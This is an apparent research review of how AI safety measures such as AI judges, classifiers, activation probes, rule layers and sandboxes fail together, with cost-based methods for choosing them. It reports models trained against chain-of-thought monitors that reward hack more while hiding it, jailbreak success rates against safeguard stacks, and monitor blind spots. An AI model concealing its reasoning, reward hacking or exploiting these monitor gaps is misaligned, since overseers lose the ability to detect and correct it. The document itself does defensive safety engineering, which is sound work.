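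Compatibility is a bigger problem when choosing methods from the table. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering combine fairly easily, because companies can apply them to a model that has already learned most of its abilities. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Scientist AI needs a new architecture and new training methods. Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that includes debate, and they consider it an open question whether debate works in practice. The pair that looks best in the table therefore combines a method that developers can use now with one that may never be ready.

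Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and present it as a demonstration that such comparisons are possible. They chose a sample of methods and conditions, and a different sample could change the counts. They deliberately left out weaknesses specific to one narrow family of methods, such as debate's failure if people are as easily persuaded of falsehoods as of truths.

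The table also leaves out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, which the paper describes as promising additions because they differ so much from the methods in the table. A developer worried about early deception might therefore do better to buy a tighter sandbox than to wait for debate, though the table isn't enough to decide between them.

### When one safeguard weakens another

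Adding a method to a set can also change how well the others work. For example, Dung and Mai raise the possibility that if developers use representation engineering in training, a model may learn to deceive more effectively instead of learning not to deceive. This is their main reason for marking the method as a failure under dangerous generalisation.

Google has measured a similar effect. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to this reasoning. A model reward hacks when it finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly.

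Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in hacking-related terms alone would make the penalty look successful.

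This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence about why hacking itself increased.

A monitor could miss many more hacks as a result. One that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning and no others would miss 112 out of 1,000 at the start of the run. If hacks became 26% more common, it would miss about 459 out of 1,260 by the end, roughly four times as many. If the penalty instead made hacks rarer, it would have to eliminate 69% of them to keep the number of undetected hacks from rising.

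More generally, suppose that a new safeguard multiplies the number of harmful attempts by r and raises an existing safeguard's miss probability from m to m′. The new safeguard reduces the harm that gets through only if

r × m′ < m

The formulas for correlated layers do not account for interference between safeguards. They keep each layer's miss probability fixed when another layer is added, so an extra layer that can block harm is at worst useless. When safeguards interfere, an extra one can make the system less safe, even if it costs nothing and raises no false alarms.

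Developers have a reason to risk training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that such a monitor can catch far more than one that sees only actions and outputs. It also found that training against the monitor can improve behaviour when the pressure is light. Under enough pressure, however, models learn to hide their intent. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi concludes that developers should never train a model on the signal they use to detect its misbehaviour. Google likewise cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

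A developer who wants to use a detector for training should budget for a second and keep it out of training. The second detector should preferably not read the same reasoning as the first, since a model that has learned to hide its intent from one will probably hide it from the other.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. After such an accident, a developer may overlook ways in which a model games its training, or mistake bad behaviour for an honest error. The damage to the claims in Anthropic's risk report is limited, because those claims relied little on monitoring the reasoning. But companies sometimes use one model's reasoning to start training the next, which could then inherit some of the tendency to conceal its reasoning. A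 mistake in training one model could therefore make monitoring its successors less effective, however much the developer spends on it.

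## Measured overlap between filters, classifiers and AI judges

Dung and Mai used arguments to compare alignment methods, but in 2026 several researchers measured how often constraint measures fail together. Many of the safeguards they tested are AI judges, language models that give a verdict on a prompt, an answer or a planned action.

### One rule layer and four judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang tested five safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as running a command or changing a database. One is a rule layer, which compares the proposed action with 174 text patterns. The other four are general-purpose chat models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic. Each safeguard can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions and counted misses on the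 560 that should be blocked.

Two of the judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 10.5% of these dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rule layer missed slightly more than either judge, 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both it and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, Haiku would have stopped 30 and the rule layer 52.

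Those figures count an action sent for review as caught. The next table counts only blocked actions as caught, which suits a system with no reviewer on duty. Its last column gives the number of independent layers of typical quality that would let through as much harm.

| Safeguards | Dangerous actions that all of them missed, out of 560 | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
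| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

A pair of judges would score between 1.02 and 1.17 if their misses overlapped completely, so a second judge helps, but only a little. One judge with the rule layer missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges did. The score in the bottom row is very rough because it is based on only two joint misses.

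When several layers are already in place, the important figure for a new one is its added coverage, the number of harmful cases it stops that the others would miss. The three Claude judges together missed 32 actions. Adding GPT-5.5 would reduce this to 19, and adding the rule layer instead would reduce it to 4. On average across the four possible sets of three judges, the rule layer caught 21.5 of the actions a set missed, and the fourth judge caught 5.5.

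Improving one layer can also leave the combined coverage unchanged. When Yang added a pack of cloud computing rules to the rule layer, that layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the pack added no coverage to any of the four sets of three judges, because each set already stopped every action the pack newly caught. The rule layer's scores alone would have made the pack look worthwhile. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions still made nine additional catches across the four sets. The cloud result comes from only one rule pack, and another might do better.

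Rules work much less well against dangers their writers did not anticipate. One of Yang's three sets of actions covers areas that the standard rules do not target, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains. The rule layer missed 52.9% of dangerous actions on that set, compared with about 6% on the other two. Pairing a judge with the rules beat pairing it with another judge in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the largest set, but in only one of 12 on the set the rules do not target. The rule layer comes from Yang's AgentTrust software, and its developers tuned it on one of the two sets where it did well.

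Yang then tested the layers on 558 risky shell scripts from another team's benchmark. Every layer missed most of them, and the pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that rules and judges fail independently. Yang detected no correlation between them in the main data, but there were so few joint misses that a real correlation could easily have gone undetected. Yang's main standard for independence required that a miss by one layer change the odds of a miss by the other by no more than a factor of two. None of the four pairs met this standard, and three had too little data to meet it even if the layers were perfectly independent. Yang rejected a looser standard that all four pairs met, because two judges whose misses clearly overlapped also met it.

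### Seven safeguards under attack

Unlike Yang, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran automated attacks against their safeguards, using 100 harmful requests and repeating each attack three times. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The seven safeguards were two filters for odd-looking text, a classifier trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers, two probes of the model's internal activity, an instruction urging the model to refuse, and the vote over scrambled copies of the prompt.

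Whether safeguards "fail together" can mean three different things, depending on how researchers test them. Researchers can attack each safeguard separately, writing new prompts for each, and check whether the same harmful behaviours get through. They can give every safeguard the same inputs, as the formula for φ assumes. Or they can assemble the whole stack and attack that.

None of these results predicts the others. Two safeguards may both be vulnerable on a request about explosives, but to different prompts, so each would catch the prompt that got past the other. An attacker facing the whole stack needs a single prompt that gets past every safeguard, which may be much harder to find. But safeguards that change the prompt or the instructions can interfere with later ones.

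In the separate attacks, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65 for the 15 pairs that did not include the classifier. These values alone are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found similar correlations when they attacked the model three times with no safeguard. The correlation between those runs averaged 0.62, with estimates ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026.

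The correlation probably arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguards are in place. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards are still not independent, since a correlation of 0.6 is far from zero, but there is no good reason to attribute the correlation to any particular pair.

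Five of the seven safeguards also had little effect. The attack succeeded against them between 72% and 75% of the time, compared with 74% against the unprotected model. Attacks on these five will tend to succeed on the same requests because each is practically an attack on the unprotected model.

On the 800 shared prompts, the text filter and the probe that blocked nothing had a φ of exactly 1 with each other and with the unprotected model, so the correlation between them need not indicate a common blind spot. The classifier blocked 786 of the prompts.

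A developer who buys a safeguard for its high block rate may get little added coverage. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the other probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%). Nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway, so the probe added almost no coverage, and its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

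### Attacking the whole stack

The classifier did so much of the work that Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it. There are several ways to estimate how well those six protect Vicuna together:

| Six safeguards without the classifier | Requests on which the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Requests that succeeded in all six separate attacks | 47% |
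| Attack on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Strongest safeguard alone | 65% |

The product is far too low partly because each separate rate includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times. The 47% figure doesn't have this error but is still too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers.

Luck in the attack may also explain some of the seven-to-nine-point gaps that Alotaibi and Ahmed found for four pairs of safeguards. If two runs each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%, even with no safeguard present. That seven-point shortfall is about as large as the gaps they found. Whatever the cause, a developer can't calculate the stack's figure by combining results from separate attacks. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member.

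With all seven safeguards in place, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3% for the classifier alone. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance in 300 attempts. The increase in false alarms was much clearer. The full stack refused 83% of the harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, more than the predicted 60%, while the classifier alone led to refusals on 26%. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

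The classifier hardly helped against a second automated attack, which succeeded 22% of the time against the unprotected model and 19% of the time against the classifier. The first attack succeeded against the classifier only 3% of the time, even though it used about 30 times as much search effort. The second result therefore weakens what seemed to be a strong case for buying only the classifier.

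The instruction urging the model to refuse was the best safeguard against the second attack, cutting the attack's success rate to 7%, but it had no effect on the first. A developer who tested with only one of the attacks would therefore have kept the wrong safeguard for the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test the full stack against the second attack, so its effect there is unknown.

On Llama-2, the first attack succeeded so rarely that the comparison between pairs was unreliable. The three correlations between runs without safeguards were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. With only two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have reported 0.50 and wrongly concluded that it was a reliable benchmark that no pair exceeded. The six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks on this model, no better than the 5.3% for its strongest layer.

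The same difficulty applies to any safeguard that almost never fails, because it produces too few misses to measure a correlation. This method is therefore least informative about the safeguards a developer would most like to rely on. The results also come from two small, old models and single-message attacks, so they may not carry over to current models or to agents.

### Nine judges and about two votes

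A developer might use judges from many companies to avoid shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

The nine judges were worth 2.18 effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five judges were worth 1.96, so the last four added little. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

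Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on about one in 25,000. If one correct judge were enough to prevent harm, the panel would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers.

Questions with no clear answer presumably account for some of the overlap, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the people agreed. Rewording the instructions or making the models' answers more random hardly changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, so the extra computation made the panel slightly less diverse.

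Much larger panels do no better by this measure. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on three sets of similar questions.

Majority voting can also fail to use the differences between models. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models on three benchmarks. In every group, at least one of the weaker models correctly answered a question that the strongest got wrong. But the majority vote beat the strongest model in 10% of groups on one benchmark, 5% on another and 0.6% on the third. A stack of safeguards in which any layer can block would act on a single correct objection, but it would also raise more false alarms.

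None of these judge panels made safety decisions. Kohli's questions test language understanding. In a further test, the nine judges chose the better of two chatbot answers and were worth 1.99 votes. Yang's results for judges of agent actions are similar, which makes it more likely that the pattern extends to safety.

### How the test changes the answer

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of Yang's 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer, far more than any other safeguard. It was easily the best judge if those escalations count as catches, with a 1.4% miss rate, but an ordinary one if they count as misses, which raises the rate to 9.8%. Counting them as misses also raised its correlation with the other judges from 0.15–0.25 to at least 0.33, and widened the rule layer's advantage over a fourth judge from 31 catches against 21 to 86 against 22. Yang found that five conclusions depended on this choice. A company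 that counts escalations as catches should budget for the people who will review them.

Test cases can reveal their own answers. Many of Yang's test cases came with a human-written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that identified the threat. Yang hid the descriptions from the judges in the main test. When a DeepSeek judge saw them, its misses on the unfamiliar set fell from seven to zero. Showing every judge the same hint could make a whole panel look much safer than it would be in use.

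The model that does the judging may not be the one the developer requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and for 36 of these the only sign was a field in the log. The version can matter a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions in the main test, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later test.

The overlap changed less than the miss rates when Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models. Pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and pairs of a judge and the rule layer were worth 1.88 to 2.18, almost the same as before. A developer may therefore be able to reuse an old estimate of which layers overlap for longer than an old estimate of their miss rates.

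Even a stable correlation does not reveal its cause. Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of the judges' extra joint failure came from cases that were hard for all the safeguards, depending on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and on the definition of a miss. The rest could come from a weakness the judges share or from difficulty the measure did not capture.

The estimate also depends on the summary statistic. Li and colleagues found that their 32 judges were worth about two independent votes by one measure, 2.3 to 3.8 by another, and 4.2 to 6.5 by a third. The highest range describes how varied the judges' errors were, and a more varied panel can still give worse answers.

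Kim found a more basic problem with one simple measure of diversity, how often at least one of two models is wrong. This measure's rank correlation with the models' average inaccuracy was between 0.97 and 0.99, so a developer who used it to pick a diverse set of judges would mostly be picking inaccurate ones.

### Different companies or different mechanisms

Judges from different companies have been only slightly more independent than judges from the same company. In Kohli's panel, the average φ was about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies reduced the panel's value to 1.93 votes, apparently because the best judges get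 the same hard questions wrong.

Yang found the same with judges of agent actions. Pairing the DeepSeek judge with each of the other four gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, hardly different from the 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. A second supplier may still be worth having in case the first has an outage.

Combining safeguards that work by different mechanisms looks more promising. The rule layer and the judges are the clearest case, since the rule layer doesn't use a language model. There is also some evidence from learned safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity with two classifiers, on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the system. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's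 stopped substantially more attacks than using either alone, while combining the two classifiers helped only modestly.

All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference presumably came from what each took as input. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers used the same exchanges to choose the weights for the average and to measure it.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity may not provide a check independent of the model's own judgement, though. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested such monitors on 15 open models. It compared each monitor with the model's own refusals, with the monitor set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read the activity just before the model replies caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused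 32%.

But those monitors' scores largely followed each model's own decision whether to refuse. Wording that makes a model less inclined to refuse also lowers the score, so such a monitor is weakest when the model is fully willing to help. Some of the apparent gain also came from refusals that the researchers' automatic search for refusal phrases had missed.

Monitors that read the activity earlier, at the end of the user's request, were much more independent of the refusal decision but worse at detecting harmful requests. On reworded prompts, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harmful requests better than Latent Guard, a published monitor of this type, did on any of the 15 models. Mishra and colleagues effectively had to choose between a better detector that mostly agreed with the model and a more independent one that performed poorly.

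*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that, for requests in the mildest wording and with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, Latent Guard caught 66% of the harmful requests that the model refused and 24% of those it answered. If a model refused 80% of harmful requests, the monitor would catch about 58% of all harmful requests when tested alone, but only 24% of those the model answered. The correlation between the monitor's misses and the model's would be about 0.34, similar to that between two AI judges. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent.

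A different mechanism helps if it gives a layer different information and the layer can use that information well. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, the filter for odd-looking text worked quite differently from the classifier, but it stopped none of the fluent prompts from their main attack. Yang's rules added a lot on familiar actions but much less on unfamiliar ones.

### Alignment and containment

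Of the existing studies, those comparing monitors with refusals come closest to measuring the overlap between alignment and constraints. None of them includes a sandbox or permission limits, so the overlap between alignment and containment remains unmeasured. This is a serious gap for anyone dividing a budget among the three kinds of safeguard.

There are reasonable arguments for both a small overlap and a large one. A sandbox does not read prompts, so a message that persuades a model not to refuse should have no effect on the sandbox. But a model capable enough to hide bad intentions during training may also be unusually good at finding flaws in a sandbox. In the Hugging Face incident, neither the agents' training nor their isolated environment prevented the attack. This shows that both layers can fail at once, but one incident is not enough to estimate how correlated their failures are.

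Measuring this would also take much more work than running two classifiers on a list of prompts. A classifier can be tested on any text, but a sandbox is tested only when an agent tries to do something harmful. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of its runs. To show with 95% confidence that the sandbox fails in fewer than 1% of those cases, a developer would need about 300 misbehaving runs without an escape, which means about 30,000 runs in total. Tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour would reduce the number of runs needed, but the result might hold only for such tasks.

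## Choosing safeguards when their failures are correlated

A developer whose safety training misses 10% of harmful cases can afford one more safeguard. Three candidates cost the same: a second training method that misses 20% of cases, a classifier from the same model family that also misses 20%, and a permission rule that misses 40%. If each candidate failed independently of the safety training, the share of harmful cases that both safeguards miss would be 2% with either of the first two and 4% with the permission rule, so the rule would be the worst choice.

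The ranking reverses if some of the candidates can fail for the same reasons as the training. The numbers in the table are invented, and γ is the probability that a shared cause defeats both safeguards.

| Added safeguard | Misses alone | γ | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second training method | 20% | 8% | 2% | 8.3% |
| Classifier from the same model family | 20% | 5% | 2% | 5.8% |
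| Permission rule | 40% | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The last column comes from the shared-cause model, in which a safeguard's miss probability is pᵢ = γ + (1 − γ)qᵢ, where qᵢ is its miss probability when the shared cause is absent. Solving for qᵢ gives (pᵢ − γ)/(1 − γ). Putting this into the model's joint miss probability, γ + (1 − γ)q₁q₂, gives

joint miss probability = [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁ − p₂)γ] / (1 − γ)

For the classifier, this is (0.02 + 0.7 × 0.05)/0.95, or 5.8%. Setting the formula equal to the permission rule's 4% gives γ = 0.02/0.74, so the rule is the better purchase if the probability of a shared cause is above about 2.7%. At that threshold, the miss correlation is about 0.17, half of what the published figures imply for Latent Guard and the refusals of the model it monitors.

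A γ of 2.7% means shared causes account for about a quarter of the training's misses. If the training missed 1% of cases, the break-even γ would be 0.25%, again about a quarter of its misses. As the first safeguard improves, rarer shared causes can change which partner is best.

A developer could compare the candidates without estimating γ by collecting the cases that the training misses and testing every candidate on them. Of these cases, the second training method misses 83%, the classifier 58% and the rule 40%. Performance on the other 90% of cases doesn't matter for this choice, because the training already catches them.

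The zero is the least trustworthy number in the table, because nobody has measured how strongly alignment and containment failures are correlated. But even if the rule isn't perfectly independent, it is still better than the classifier as long as its γ is below about 3.2%.

### Shared causes in the allocation problem

Reliability engineers reached a similar conclusion for hardware. In *Optimization of system reliability in the presence of common cause failures*, Ramirez-Marquez and Coit (2007) added shared causes of failure to the redundancy allocation problem. They wrote three versions because shared causes act differently in different systems. Theirs was the first work on the problem to both include shared causes and let designers mix component types freely. Their solutions support the view that accounting for shared causes changes the preferred design.

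Others have extended this idea to systems whose parts can work at several levels instead of just working or failing. Coit and Zio credit Levitin with introducing shared causes of failure into the optimisation of such systems. In *Heterogeneous redundancy optimization for multi-state series–parallel systems subject to common cause failures*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2010) looked for the cheapest design that reaches a required reliability when excessive heat, humidity, vibration or shock can make components fail.

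The earlier example with two threats shows how the best plan can change. Each misuse layer costs 2 units and misses 20% of cases, and each loss-of-control layer costs 3 units and misses 30%. Now suppose half of each loss-of-control layer's misses come from a cause that all such layers share, so γ is 15%. The developer can also buy one loss-of-control layer of a different type, which costs 3 units, misses 50% of cases and shares no cause of failure with the others. The budget is 13 units.

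| Plan | Stops both threats, if all layers are independent | Stops both threats, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 misuse layers, 3 ordinary loss-of-control layers | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| 3 misuse layers, 2 ordinary loss-of-control layers | 90.3% | 81.7% |
| 2 misuse layers, 2 ordinary loss-of-control layers, 1 of the different type | 91.7% | 87.5% |

When failures were independent, the third ordinary loss-of-control layer was the best use of the money. With the shared cause, it only cuts the joint miss probability for loss of control from 17.6% to 15.5%, while a third misuse layer does slightly more good and costs one unit less. So if only ordinary layers were available, the developer should move money away from loss of control, even though it has become the more dangerous of the two threats. The different type of layer changes this because it halves the joint miss probability for loss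 of control, despite being by far the worst layer on its own.

In *Component redundancy allocation in optimal cost preventive maintenance scheduling*, Siopa, Garção and Silva (2013) choose how many parallel components a system should have, and when to service them, to minimize its lifetime cost. In their formula too, adding components leaves the shared-cause term unchanged, and they mention diversity as a way to reduce it.

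### Mixing methods that find different faults

The shared-cause model is rather crude, because a case either defeats every layer or is equally easy for all of them. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the difficulty model to a similar allocation problem. A team has a fixed amount of effort for finding faults in a program and can put it all into one method or divide it between methods. As with separately written programs, repeating one method never does better than independence would predict, but combining two different methods can.

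The data came from an experiment with simulated railway signalling programs. Researchers trained computer science students to check the code by reading it or to test what the program did. The 27 checkers and 36 testers whose results counted then looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. Fifteen percent of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

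From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that two people would be expected to leave behind:

| Effort | First program | Second program | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One check and one test | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

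A single test missed 48.3% of faults and a single check missed 42.6%, but replacing the second check with a test still cut the remaining faults by more than a fifth. Even in the first program, where the two methods' misses were slightly positively correlated, the replacement cut them by about 15%. So a second type of safeguard can be worth choosing even if its misses overlap somewhat with the first, because a second safeguard of the first type may overlap more.

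A little algebra shows where the advantage comes from. Let θA(i) be the chance that method A misses fault i, and θB(i) the same for method B. Then

share missed by A and B = ½ (share missed by A twice + share missed by B twice) − ½ × average of (θA − θB)²

For the two programs together, the first part is 27.5% and the second is 8.6%, which leaves 18.9%. If two rounds of A work exactly as well as two rounds of B, one round of each works better than two rounds of either, unless A and B have the same miss rate on every fault. A team that can afford only two of three such methods should pick the pair whose miss rates differ most.

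The condition depends on how well each method works when the team uses it twice, so two methods that look equally good after one round may not meet it. A manager can sometimes meet the condition by adjusting how much of each method the team uses. For example, Littlewood and colleagues suggest giving testers more time until testing is as effective as checking. An AI developer could do something similar by choosing the size of a classifier.

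Without that condition, mixing can be the wrong choice even if the methods have opposite strengths. For a hypothetical program in which half the faults are of a kind that testers find easily, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that two tests would leave 19.2% of the faults and one of each method would leave 19.4%. But the calculation treats all faults of one kind as equally hard to find, which makes repeated tests look better than they are. Using the experiment's miss rates for individual faults raises the figure for two tests to about 23% and hardly changes the figure for the mix, so the mix would probably do better. Mixing is still the wrong choice when B is much better than A on every kind of fault, because two rounds of B will then beat one of each whatever the correlation.

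### Buying added coverage

AI developers can usually avoid both models, because they can run every candidate safeguard on the same cases and see which ones it misses. The results form a table with a row for each case and a column for each safeguard. The developer then buys whatever stops the most cases that would otherwise get through:

1. Collect harmful cases for every threat, and harmless cases that resemble real use. Give each harmful case a weight for how common and how damaging that kind of case is.
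2. Run every candidate on every case, and record what it misses and what it wrongly blocks.
3. Cross out the harmful cases that the safeguards already in place stop.
4. For each candidate that fits the remaining budget and the false-alarm limit, add up the weights of the remaining cases it stops and divide by its cost.
5. Buy the candidate with the highest result, cross out the cases it stops, and repeat from step 4.
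6. Assemble the chosen safeguards and test them together.

In a small example with 20 equally weighted cases and three safeguards that cost the same, safeguard A misses cases 1 to 4, B misses cases 1 to 3 and case 5, and C misses cases 13 to 20.

| Safeguard | Cases missed alone | Cases left with A | Cases left with A, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | – |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
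| C | 8 | 0 | 1.6 |

A developer who ranked the safeguards by their individual scores would buy A and B, and cases 1, 2 and 3 would get through. Under the procedure, the developer buys A and crosses out the 16 cases A stops. Of the four that remain, B stops one and C stops all four, so C is the better second purchase if it costs less than four times as much as B. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* found the same pattern in a test with hundreds of cases, where a rule layer added about four times as much coverage as a fourth AI judge. With only 20 cases, as in this example, a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

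One table can cover every threat at once. A monitor that protects against both misuse and loss of control then gets credit for both, because its column includes both kinds of case. This addresses the earlier problem that two separate teams might each reject such a monitor as too expensive.

The cases have to come from the developer's own system. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, on two sets of violations. The classifier missed 15% of the first set and 46% of the second, which consisted of hidden instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. It blocked about the same share of harmless actions in both tests (9% and 10%). Meta built it to recognise harmful content, which only partly overlaps with actions that break an agent's rules. A developer who filled in the classifier's column from the first result would have greatly overestimated how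 much it adds against the second threat.

False alarms need a separate count for each combination of safeguards, because two safeguards may block the same harmless cases. Suppose that, out of 100 harmless cases, A and B block the same one and C blocks three others. A and B together block one, but A and C together block four. If users will accept at most three false alarms, the developer can't buy C after A, although doing so would have stopped every harmful case. It makes sense to try C with a stricter threshold for blocking before rejecting it. One convenient method is to enter each threshold as a separate candidate and buy at most one version of C.

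A safeguard bought early may become unnecessary if later ones stop everything it stops. The developer should therefore try removing each safeguard in turn and spend any savings on something else.

### When buying one at a time is good enough

The procedure is another greedy rule, so it can miss the best set. Suppose again that there are 20 cases, and that the developer can afford two equally priced safeguards. P stops cases 1 to 10, Q stops cases 11 to 20, and G stops cases 5 to 15. The developer buys G first because it stops the most cases, 11. The developer then buys Q, which stops five more, for a total of 16. P and Q together would have stopped all 20.

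There is a limit to how badly this can go, thanks to a property called submodularity. Let f(S) be the total weight of the cases that a set of safeguards S stops. The function f is submodular if adding a safeguard e to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T), whenever S is part of T and e is not in T

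Coverage has this property. If e stops a case that everything in T misses, everything in S misses it too, so e would also add that case to the coverage of S. In the first example, B adds 16 cases on its own and only one after A. The argument doesn't depend on probabilities, so it holds however strongly the safeguards' misses are correlated.

Suppose that all the safeguards cost the same and the developer can afford k of them. Adding the best k safeguards to those bought so far would close the gap between the harm the developer currently stops and the most it could stop with k safeguards, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of that gap. Each greedy purchase closes at least as much, so after k purchases the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy set therefore stops at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the harm that the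 best set would stop. If the developer already has some safeguards, the same guarantee applies to the additional harm that new ones could stop.

When safeguards have different costs, choosing them by coverage per unit of cost has no such guarantee. Stanford's *Outbreak Detection in Networks*, a set of course notes on sensor placement, gives a simple example. In a version with safeguards, a developer has a budget of 100 and can choose between a filter that costs 1 and stops 2 cases and a classifier that costs 100 and stops 100. The filter has the better ratio, so the developer buys it and can no longer afford the classifier. The notes recommend running the procedure twice, once ranking candidates by the ratio and once by coverage alone, and keeping the better set. This guarantees half of the 63%.

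To recover the full 63%, Itkin (2026), in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, uses a method that tries every starting set of up to three purchases, completes each one by the ratio rule, and keeps the best result. With 20 candidates there are 1,351 starting sets, counting the empty one, which a computer can check quickly. Itkin also points out that the guarantee applies to the value achieved with a fixed budget. A developer who must instead reach a fixed safety target might spend considerably more than necessary, and the possible excess grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

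Even a 63% guarantee is weak for safety work. If the best affordable set stops 99% of harmful cases, the greedy set is only guaranteed to stop about 63%, so about 37% could get through instead of 1%. Greedy selection usually does much better than its guarantee, but with 20 candidates and a completed table, a computer can check all of the roughly one million sets, so there is no need to rely on it.

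The one-at-a-time method is more useful when the table isn't reliable and the developer has to build and test each combination. Choosing five safeguards from 20 this way means testing 90 combinations, rather than all 15,504 possible sets of five. But the table is least reliable when safeguards affect one another, which is also when submodularity can fail. The proof assumes that any safeguard can block a case on its own, which isn't true of a cascade in which two classifiers must agree. It also assumes that adding one safeguard never changes what another does, which isn't true when training teaches a model to hide its reasoning from a monitor.

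A false-alarm limit also means the standard guarantee no longer applies, because it covers only a single budget. One cautious fix is to treat the limit as a second budget and count each safeguard's separate false-alarm rate against it. If the safeguards don't interfere with one another, their combined rate can't exceed the sum of their separate rates, but this method will reject some sets that users would have accepted.

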